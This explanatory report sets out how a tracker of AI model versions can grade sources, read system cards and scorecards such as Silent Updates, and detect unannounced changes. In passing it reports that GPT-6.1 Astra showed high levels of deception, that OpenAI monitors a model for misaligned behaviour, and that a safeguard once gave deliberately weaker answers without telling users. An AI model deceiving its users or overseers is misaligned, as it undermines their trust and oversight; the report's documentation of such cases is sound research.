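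Small differences in score between companies mean little. If all the criteria counted equally, moving three of them from 50% to 75% would raise a total by just over one point, enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI also discloses that it contributed to the process of writing G42's framework, so G42's third place is worth checking against the published quotations. The scores cover only the text of each framework, so a company that ignores its written commitments can still score well, and good internal practices don't raise the score of a vague document.

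METR's nine components work well as subject tags for a tracker, and SaferAI's criteria work well as a checklist for splitting a long document into commitments. But both organizations assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so their results don't describe the current version.

### Documents about how models should behave

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has a similar document called a constitution. They belong in the record because safety frameworks can depend on them. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic plans to monitor its AI development for training processes or data that are out of line with the constitution. If Anthropic rewrites the constitution, it will be monitoring for different things, even if the scaling policy stays the same.

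Documents that describe how a model should behave should still be a separate type. A line stating that a model should refuse a certain request describes an aim, and the developer does not break a promise each time the model falls short. The tracker should label changes to such lines "added", "removed" or "reworded", and keep "strengthened" and "weakened" for passages in which the developer commits itself to something. A new edition also doesn't show that any model changed that day, because the developer may apply it only to models it has yet to train. The tracker should link an edition to a model's entry only if the developer states that it used that edition for that model.

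## Grading sources by reliability and type of evidence

A tracker needs one grade for the source and another for the claim. OpenAI knows more than anyone else about its own models, but its deprecations page lists `gpt-4o-audio`, which may never have existed under that name. A user of the company's forum, with no known track record, posted a useful list of aliases and their targets. Grading only the source would lead a tracker to accept the doubtful name and ignore the useful list.

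### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence services have long graded reports this way, using a system the British Admiralty developed during the Second World War. They rate the source with a letter and the information with a number. The table shortens NATO's 2003 definitions, which Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by an independent source |
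| B | Usually reliable: right before, but some doubt remains | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports support it but may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use gives some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but no conflict with what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with what is known |
| E | Unreliable: deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information |
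| F | Cannot be judged: a new source | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

NATO tells raters to judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the claim's credibility (the number) independently. An unknown person's claim gets F1 if an independent source confirms it, and a trusted source's claim gets A5 if it contradicts the other evidence.

Raters rarely use such mixed grades. Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975) describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of all ratings were one of the six matching pairs, from A1 to F6, and 74% were B2. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources tend to supply true information. But when a rater gives three in four reports the same grade, readers learn very little from it about any of them.

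Samet then tested how 37 army captains, near the end of an intelligence course, understood the scales. Given either the letter or the number from a grade, they had to estimate the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten captains treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the army's manual required, while 27 expected them to match. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not make the two judgments independently.

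The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. When a "fairly reliable" source reported that an attack was coming, their estimates of the probability ranged from 40% to 80%. Samet had already excluded 12 officers for incoherent answers, so the spread among ordinary users may be wider. When the captains saw both the letter and the number of a grade, the number influenced their estimates more. On average, they gave a report graded E1 a 75% chance of being true and one graded A5 only 38%.

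The letter F means only that nobody has used the source before, but the 27 captains who linked the scales treated it as a mark against the source. They thought a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to be "improbable" (21%) as "confirmed" (9%). A tracker that treats F this way will undervalue researchers who have just started publishing.

Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single probability that the report is true, and 21 of the captains also preferred a single scale. One number is easier to use in a calculation, but a reader who sees "60%" can't tell whether the weak point is the source or the claim, or what further evidence to look for. A tracker does better to keep both grades and publish its definitions. It can also require graders to explain the claim's number in writing without mentioning the source's reputation, so they are less likely to base it on the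 source's letter.

NATO's definitions also lead to a low grade for the first accurate report of a sudden change, because grades 4 and 5 depend on conflict with what is already known. For example, a strict rater would have given a 4 or 5 to the report that OpenAI was dropping the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Trackers should therefore date each grade and revise it when new evidence arrives.

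### A ladder of evidence types

The Admiralty number shows how well a claim fits with other information, but not how the source learned it, which British police forces do record. College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out five grades for information, including A for what the source witnessed, B for second-hand information supported by separate first-hand evidence, and C for second-hand information alone. The evidence supporting a B must not come from the same original source, so ten news articles based on one OpenAI blog post would not corroborate the post.

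A tracker of AI models needs categories that suit its own material. The ranking below starts with the evidence that other people can check most directly.

| Evidence type | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API response | Which model name the host reported for one request at one time | Whether the weights match the name |
| Archived official page | What the company published on a given date | Whether the text was accurate |
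| Developer's statement | What the company announced or promised | Whether it did what it said |
| Independent measurement | How the deployed system behaved in a particular test | Which part of the system caused the behaviour |
| News report with named sources | What an identifiable person said about events the company may not have published | Whether that person was right |
| Anonymous report | That there is something to look into | Who is speaking and how they know |
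| Inference | Which explanation best fits the other evidence | Whether a different explanation is true |

A capture of a changelog can serve as two types of evidence. As an archived page, it proves that OpenAI published certain words, and as a developer's statement, it supports what those words claim. The tracker should choose the type according to the claim being recorded. The archived page is enough to support "OpenAI announced on 13 January that it had moved the alias", but "the alias moved on 13 January" also depends on OpenAI having reported the move correctly.

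The ranking of sources also depends on the question. A developer is the best source for what it announced. It is a weaker source for whether it complied with its safety framework, because it has a stake in the answer and outsiders can't see most of the work. On compliance, a relevant independent measurement outranks the developer's statement. Statements that hurt the company are an exception. When OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception, the company gained little from saying so, so the statement is easier to believe than a claim that a model had passed every test.

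Anonymous reports vary in reliability more than any other type. A newspaper that withholds a source's name normally knows who the person is and can check their job and documents. Nobody has made those checks for an unsigned forum post. Both are the same type of evidence, but they should get different letter grades for source reliability.

### How existing databases and indexes grade evidence

Epoch AI grades recorded values by how far off they might be. "Confident" means a value should be within a factor of 3 of the true one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. If the database lists a model's training compute as 10^25 operations with the label "Speculative", the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. These numerical ranges are more informative than a word such as "fairly", which Samet's captains interpreted in very different ways.

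However, a single label covers training compute, the number of parameters (the weights) and the size of the training dataset, and it reflects whichever is least certain, usually compute. A model can be labelled Speculative because Epoch AI had to estimate its compute, even if its developer has published an exact parameter count. Epoch AI explains its reasoning in a separate notes field. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, the notes give two compute estimates, one from the reported chip hours and one from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The estimates are 7.7 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about 9% apart, and the model is labelled Confident. A version tracker could label dates similarly, for example as "exact", "within a week" or "within a month", but should give each date its own label.

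The Future of Life Institute separates the people who gather evidence from the people who grade it. For its July 2026 index, staff searched public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, using the same search procedure for each company. They preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting, and added answers to a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence by company and indicator in grading sheets, which the institute publishes. Each of the seven reviewers gave a company one letter grade for each domain assigned to them, such as risk assessment. They decided how much weight each indicator deserved, but did not score the 37 indicators individually. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains.

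Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index can check the evidence but not how reviewers turned it into grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that some chose A and others F. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its evidence on safety frameworks draws on SaferAI's indicators and files, so the index and SaferAI's ratings don't count as two independent sources when they agree about a framework.

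*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides transparency into 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. One is whether the developer discloses a change log, and another is whether it discloses the quantization of the model that customers receive. Graders can answer narrow questions like these more consistently than they can grade a company's "information sharing" from A to F. However, a company gains as much from satisfying a minor indicator as from satisfying an important one.

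The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven of the 13 companies scored did so. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and people to review every item the agents found. Companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher. They may be more open, or they may have pointed to disclosures that an outside search would miss. A tracker that reuses these scores should therefore record whether each one is based on a company's own report or on the researchers' search.

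Comparing totals from different years requires similar care. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but between those years the researchers rewrote the indicators and started scoring companies that had not submitted reports. Changes in a single disclosure are firmer evidence. For example, Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

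Grading a source only by its publisher can miss errors made by the site that describes it. On the AI safety site Longterm Wiki, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (METR Analysis)*, a page about METR's comparison of safety frameworks, shows a credibility rating of four out of five, explained as "Rating inherited from publication venue: METR". According to the wiki's summary, METR published the piece in March 2025, but the copy stored on the same page is the December 2025 edition. That edition discusses California's SB 53, so the wiki's error would lead someone who relied on the summary to date the discussion nine months too early.

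The same publisher-based rule would give four out of five to anything METR publishes, whether a table of quotations, an experiment or a guess about the future. Its rating is a reasonable initial letter grade for a source nobody has had time to examine, but it can't serve as the grade for a claim.

### Five claims about GPT-5.6 Sol

The table grades five claims about one release, using the Admiralty letters and numbers together with the ladder.

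| Claim | Source | Evidence type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's changelog | Developer's statement | A2 |
| The alias `gpt-5.6` pointed to `gpt-5.6-sol` on 3 September | OpenAI's documentation | Archived official page | B2 |
| The US government restricted the model | Future of Life Institute | Second-hand account of a developer's statement | B3 |
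| The June system card describes the model that customers got in July | The tracker's own reasoning | Inference | F3 |
| OpenAI followed its safety framework before the release | OpenAI's own account | Developer's statement | C3 |

The launch date gets a 2 because sites that republish OpenAI's notices are not independent. The grade could rise to 1 if a tracker had called the model successfully on 9 July after failing on 8 July. The alias gets a B because OpenAI's model page is known to list aliases incompletely. An API response would add less evidence for the alias, since the name in the response also comes from OpenAI.

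The claim about the government is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute writes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, and that similar restrictions later applied to "the latest OpenAI Sol model". The institute does not give that model's identifier, but in July the latest was GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites OpenAI for the claim, so the tracker should find OpenAI's document, and if possible the government's order, before raising the grade.

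The institute had also stopped collecting evidence for its panel on 3 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced the model. The sentence comes from the introduction, which did not go through the process that produced the grades. Small errors elsewhere in the index, such as a reference to "eight companies" just before a list of nine, are another reason to choose B over A. OpenAI did limit the model to selected partners until 9 July, which fits the claim, but it could have done so for its own reasons.

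The system card covers the June preview. It probably also describes the model that OpenAI released to everyone in July, but the tracker has to infer this, which makes the tracker the source of that claim. A new tracker has no record of past accuracy, so under NATO's definitions it has to grade itself F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged.

The letter grade should describe how reliable a source is on a particular subject, and the record should name that subject. OpenAI, for example, gets an A for the launch date but a C for compliance. The number grade of 3 for compliance assumes that no evidence from outside the company confirms or contradicts its account.

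### Testing whether graders agree

If two people would grade the same claim differently, the published grade depends partly on who graded it. To measure this, a tracker can have two raters judge the same items without seeing each other's answers. For example, both raters could check a safety framework for 100 possible commitments and mark each one present or absent.

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
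|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| Rater A: absent | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

A and B agree on 53 + 32 = 85 items. They would agree on some items even if both had guessed. If A marked a random 60% of items as present and B a random 61%, both would mark the same item present 36.6% of the time (0.60 × 0.61) and absent 15.6% of the time (0.40 × 0.39). Chance agreement is therefore about 52%.

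Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.522) ÷ (1 − 0.522) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figure is imprecise because it is based on only 100 items, and a rough 95% range is 0.54 to 0.83.

Kappa matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 pages for substantive edits, each marks 95 as unchanged, and they agree on 92. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. Of the five pages each rater marks as changed, only one is the same. Chance agreement is also high with the Admiralty Code if raters overuse B2. Two people who each gave B2 to 74% of reports at random would both choose it for about 55% of them.

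For ordered grades such as A to E, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between A and B as smaller than one between A and E. F should stay out of that calculation because it means "cannot be judged", which is not a step below "unreliable".

Raters can also agree and both be wrong. Samet also describes a follow-up to the army field exercise, in which officers on an intelligence course graded accuracy differently from their instructors about half the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not help. A tracker can test for this by mixing in old cases whose answer is now known, such as an alias whose target the developer later confirmed.

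The raters should discuss their disagreements only after both have submitted their answers. If a vague rule caused a disagreement, they should rewrite the rule and test it on new items, because they will remember the old ones. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard used a single rater and a later audit, which is a weaker check if the auditor can see the original scores and is influenced by them.

### Recording conflicts, corrections and missing evidence

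When two sources disagree, the tracker should keep both claims, each with its own grade and capture, and mark the field as disputed. For example, OpenAI's email and its deprecations page gave shutdown dates for GPT-5 a day apart. Both claims come from OpenAI, so they get the same letter, and the later one shouldn't get a worse number just because it arrived second. The two dates could describe the same moment in different time zones. Sending the model requests throughout both days would show when it stopped working.

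A tracker should also keep a history of its corrections. The College of Policing requires an audit trail for every amendment to an intelligence report. When officers remove details that could identify a source, they create a new report with its own number and link it to the original. A tracker can do the same by adding a corrected row that links to the old one, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. The reason should show whether the tracker made a mistake, such as mistyping a date, or the source changed, as when OpenAI postpones a shutdown. In the second case, the old date was an accurate record of what the company had announced. After finding faulty evidence, the tracker should also search for other rows that relied on it, since one bad capture may support several claims.

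An empty cell can mean that nobody looked, that someone looked and found nothing, or that the evidence exists but the tracker couldn't open it. Each case needs its own label, and the second also needs the search date and a list of the places searched. The transparency index gives no credit for information a company hasn't disclosed. That is fair for a measure of disclosure, but a missing point doesn't show that the company lacks the practice.

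How much a fruitless search proves depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of changing in a given month, and that the tracker's checks detect 60% of changes and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model changed falls to about 9%:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09

If the tracker reads only changelogs, and they list one change in ten, the same empty result lowers the chance that a change happened from 20% to just 18%.

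## What developers' own documents can and cannot establish

A system card can establish which safety tests a developer reports having run and what results it reports. To apply those results to the model customers use, readers also need to know exactly which version the developer tested and have a way to check that customers are getting it. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a chain of custody. In their August 2026 study, *Silent Updates*, they did not find a complete chain at any of nine developers.

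### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The nine developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each ran a public API and had published at least one safety document. Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each developer, covering version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatability and monitoring by outsiders. They scored seven hosts on four further questions. They set the questions and scoring rules before scoring anyone, so they could not adjust the rules to suit a result.

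One person did the scoring and collected more than 270 rows of evidence. Each score links to a row with a web address, an access date and a quotation. Where documentation had changed, the rater used Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This kind of audit catches undeserved points more easily than missed ones, because the auditor starts from the evidence the rater found.

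When every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages, API references and the appendices of system cards for a counterexample. Those findings have therefore held up to more checking than one developer's zero on a question that others passed.

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. The main results were:

| What the developer does | Developers |
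|---|---|
| Offers identifiers that contain a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of aliases and their targets | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
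| Names the snapshot that it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to a safety test | 0 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results, but they leave out the information that would tie those results to a particular served model.

### How far to trust the scores

The study contains a few slips. In one sentence, Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but give the figure as 3/9. Anyone reusing that number can check it by counting the developers in the published spreadsheet.

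The study ranks developers by points, so OpenAI is first with 23 points (62.2%) and Cohere second with 22 (62.9%). Cohere's percentage is higher because its maximum is 35 points, not 37. It has no comparable chatbot, so two one-point questions about chatbots don't apply to it. OpenAI scored zero on both, so it still leads by 23 to 22 on the 35 points open to both companies, and its first place is fair. Elsewhere in the study, Abraham and Bucknall call Cohere the highest-scoring provider, which is true only of the percentages. The different maximums also affect the average slightly. The published 44.4% is the mean number of points divided by 37, while the mean of the nine percentages is 45.0%.

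The weighting matters more than these slips. Most questions are worth one point, but those answered with a number of days, such as the notice period before a model's retirement, are worth up to three. Retirement therefore accounts for 12 of the 37 points, and the link between safety tests and served models for only 7. The table shows how much the order depends on the weighting.

| Developer | Total points | Percentage | Points for linking safety tests to versions (out of 7) |
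|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | 4 |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | 5 |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | 4 |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | 4 |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | 0 |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | 2 |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | 4 |

Meta comes last overall but ties with OpenAI on safety tests. Its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, so the rater could not check some of its features. Abraham and Bucknall marked those answers as unknown, but Meta's percentage is still out of all 37 points, so any unknown answer lowered it.

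The scores for hosts are even less informative. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four. Groq doesn't disclose the numerical precision of its models, so it must have earned its three points on the other questions, including one about identifiers that never change. Yet Groq redirects requests for some older Llama identifiers to newer models. Replicate got the same total, although its system of content hashes is much stronger.

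Developers' results depend heavily on the choice of questions, as comparison with another index shows. AI21 was second from last on the scorecard, but Wan and colleagues gave it 66 out of 100 for general transparency, well above their average. They also found that Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except two items, and more, but the scorecard ranks OpenAI higher.

Abraham and Bucknall cite the transparency index as evidence that disclosure after release is one of the industry's weakest areas. That is true of the subjects the index emphasises, such as how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. But a company could publish excellent usage statistics and still change its safety classifier without notice, so any claim that companies disclose safety changes poorly needs separate evidence.

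A low score on either measure shows only that disclosures are missing. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score on their measure is not evidence of misconduct or intent to deceive.

### Following GPT-5 from its system card to the API

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study, but OpenAI's system card doesn't connect the model names it uses to the name in the API. The card names `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers could call `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall therefore conclude that an auditor using the API cannot determine which snapshot produced the safety scores.

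Other OpenAI pages narrow the possibilities more than the study suggests. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the company explained that GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model that gives ChatGPT its best performance. ChatGPT's non-reasoning model was available separately, as `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The documentation page OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists only one dated snapshot of the reasoning model. Together these pages suggest the following links:

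| Label in the system card | Probable API identifier | Can customers still call it? |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-thinking` | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Until 11 December 2026 |
| `gpt-5-main` | `gpt-5-chat-latest`, version unknown | No, shut down on 23 July 2026 |

A tracker can enter both links as inferences. The link for `gpt-5-thinking` is stronger because it has only one dated candidate. But OpenAI could have run some tests on a slightly earlier version, or with a system prompt or classifiers different from those in the API.

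The link for `gpt-5-main` leads only to `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a name that OpenAI could point to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* lists this name under its snapshots heading, although it looks like an alias. Researchers can't avoid this problem by calling GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, because OpenAI says that this is a different model from ChatGPT's non-reasoning one.

The shutdown dates in the August copy of OpenAI's deprecations page weaken the chain further. Abraham and Bucknall count a chain as complete only if the developer names the tested version, keeps it available through the API and describes the test in enough detail for someone else to run it. Even if OpenAI now published the missing identifier for `gpt-5-main`, nobody outside the company could use the API to repeat its tests.

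### Why Anthropic comes closest

Anthropic earned the study's only point for naming the tested snapshot. The Claude Opus 4.7 system card says the evaluations were run on the final released snapshot, and Anthropic's documentation ties each recent identifier to one fixed snapshot. The point is only partly deserved, because for some dangerous abilities Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers can't call those snapshots, though reporting the worst case is a sensible way to estimate danger.

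The next question is whether an API response can be linked to a safety test, and whether Anthropic passes depends on which of the study's two definitions is used. In their table of definitions, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to match a response to the report on the served snapshot. Anthropic arguably meets that standard for Opus 4.7, since the name in the response leads to a fixed snapshot and the card covers that snapshot. When they discuss their results, Abraham and Bucknall ask instead for a way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the developer tested, which no developer offers. Their finding of zero out of nine is therefore solid under the second definition but open to dispute under the first.

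Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 follows similar rules. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. The card states that all results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and that it notes throughout which of the two Anthropic tested. A reader can therefore tell whether a score describes the model with or without the extra safeguards.

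Those safeguards can still change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic writes in the card that it favoured broad coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it will make the classifiers more precise after launch. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers instead. That was Opus 4.8 at release, but the rule works like an alias, so a newer Opus would take over those requests. Fable 5's cybersecurity test results, which Anthropic found were much like Opus 4.8's, could then go out of date without any change to Fable 5's weights.

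Anthropic makes this routing visible. Its apps show the user which model answered. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. If a customer has opted in to automatic fallback, the response shows that the fallback occurred. Abraham and Bucknall had found no developer whose API responses disclosed routing.

### System cards that change, arrive late or never appear

Developers can also edit the card itself. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 card on 11 and 25 June 2026, but the cover still gives the original date of 9 June. A changelog at the front lists the edits. Without it, they would be hard to find in a 319-page document. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* acknowledges skipping parts of the card.

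The most important edit to the card followed a change to the deployed system. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a safeguard against requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic originally wrote in the card that this safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user", according to a reader who quoted the passage in an online discussion, also titled *System Card*. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, and had rewritten the card to match.

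The quotation comes from an anonymous reader, but Anthropic's changelog confirms that the safeguard had an initial version and that the company changed both its behaviour and its description. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on this kind of work in its first days could have received deliberately weaker answers without knowing it. The change does not count as a silent update, because Anthropic linked it to a named model and a date. However, the date is when the edit was made, and the safeguard may have changed slightly earlier.

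On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its summary of the risk that the model's own goals or behaviour could cause serious harm, from "low" to "very low". An independent copy of the card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), dates from between the two edits. It has "low" in the summary but already has "very low" in a later section, so the summary was probably a mistake. Without that copy, the correction could look like an attempt to soften an unwelcome finding. The same set of edits corrected the description of a computer-aided design test. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores, so anyone who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently.

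An earlier correction concerned Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. On 24 November 2025, the company explained that it had mixed the public training and test questions and trained on a new split of them. The original chart showed scores on the public test questions, some of which the model may therefore have seen in training. A researcher who copied that chart before the correction would have had no reason to doubt it. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on questions that the test's makers keep partly private and that it had not used in training.

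Developers can also correct an error in a different document from the one that contains it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. A tracker that monitored only the earlier report would miss the correction, so the entry for that report should link to it.

To identify a late card, a tracker needs to know when customers got the model and when the tracker first captured the card. The cover date is not enough, because a developer can write a card before publishing it and, as with Fable 5, edit it later without changing the date. The record should also distinguish a missing card from one that lacks test results. Abraham and Bucknall included only developers that had published some safety documentation, and two of these, Mistral and DeepSeek, had published no numerical safety results.

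An update can leave a model without a current card even if the original arrived on time, as happened with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Why developers disclose less than they could

Developers have practical reasons to keep some parts of a deployed system changeable. Anthropic's promise of fixed weights leaves it free to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which is the software that picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model produces. OpenAI also runs safety measures outside the weights. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

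Developers may need to change such parts quickly, without waiting for a new model version. If people find a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, a developer should block it immediately, not after a week of new tests and paperwork. A detailed description of a new classifier could also help attackers get past it. Abraham and Bucknall also expect developers to resist stricter disclosure rules because of the cost and the greater exposure to audits.

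Speed and security are good reasons to delay a notice or leave out details, but rarely to hide that a change took place. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 safeguard and rewrote its description within two days. An attacker would learn very little from a line such as "safety classifier updated, 11 June", but a researcher who read it would know not to combine refusal rates from before and after that date.

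The objection about cost is harder to answer. A large service may change small parts of its software many times a day and run several versions at once, and the changes that matter would be hard to find in a log of everything. Someone would have to decide which changes warrant a notice, and Abraham and Bucknall propose thresholds for that. Anthropic's general warning that its infrastructure may change avoids this problem but gives researchers no dates.

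### What a content hash would add

Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's content hashes as proof that developers could tie safety tests to served models. A developer could publish a hash of the tested weights in the system card and return the same hash with each API response. Doing this for GPT-5 would have shown which snapshot OpenAI tested without revealing the weights.

A matching hash would not prove that the server was using those weights. Abraham and Bucknall write that someone who records Replicate's hash can later verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit. But a customer using the model over the internet can't see which files the server has loaded, and has to trust the reported hash, just as with the model name in an API response. The hash would still be useful to an inspector with access to the servers, who could recalculate it from the files. It would also replace a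 vague assurance with a specific claim, which would be riskier for a company to make falsely.

A hash also covers only the files used to compute it. If a host put a new classifier or router in front of a model, or changed the documents the system retrieves, the model's hash would stay the same even if the answers changed. Developers could publish separate hashes for the system prompt and the classifiers, which would show when these changed without revealing their contents. Readers would still need a behavioural test to tell whether a change mattered, because even slight rounding of the weights alters the hash as completely as retraining the model.

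### What reporting standards would add

Even if a card perfectly matches the served model, the safety tests it reports may have been poor. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They also raised concerns about external testers paid by Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

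A reporting standard could make the first of these problems easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives that depend on how the developer graded the test. Several would help a tracker directly:

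- the exact model version or versions tested;
- the safety measures that were active during the test;
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results;
- the time allowed for interpreting the results before release.

The criterion on safety measures matters because a low score could mean that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that a safeguard made it refuse to answer. In the second case, someone who bypassed the safeguard might get much more help than the score suggests.

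McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to describe the test itself. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but the new scores can't be compared with scores from the original, and other researchers can't repeat the test without knowing exactly what OpenAI changed.

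The standard also addresses the security objection. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Some developers already share such details privately, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Those reports came out before the standard existed, so any gaps the comparison finds do not mean that the developers broke a promise.

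The criterion on versions would have required OpenAI to identify GPT-5 more specifically than `gpt-5-thinking`. But the criterion, as summarized, does not require an identifier that customers can call, so a developer might satisfy it with an exact internal label that means nothing outside the company. A tracker should ask for both the internal label and the API identifier.

STREAM covers how developers report tests, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully. Its first version is limited to benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas such as cybersecurity. The criteria apply to the report a developer publishes with a model, so they don't cover changes made after launch, such as replacing a classifier a week later.

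## Testing whether a served model has changed

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by sending a model the same prompts on a schedule and comparing the answers.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. One task was to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

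The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its accuracy appeared to collapse. The decline disappeared on a test of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users now needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model.

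The accuracy figures above come from a revised version of the paper, which tested 500 primes and 500 composites. They are a weaker answer to the objection than they seem, because about two-thirds of the composites in the range tested, 1,000 to 20,000, are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without checking any other factor. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found mostly sound reasoning, so that version may well have done more than this, but the score alone isn't enough to tell. A tracker that finds a similar shift should record that the answers changed, without concluding that the model got worse.

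Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so they did not test whether a model had changed under a fixed name. A later study comes closer to testing for a silent update. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Any test for change also needs a baseline for how often a single version gives a different answer when asked again. Chen and colleagues measured rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to the same paper.

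### Comparing two sets of answers
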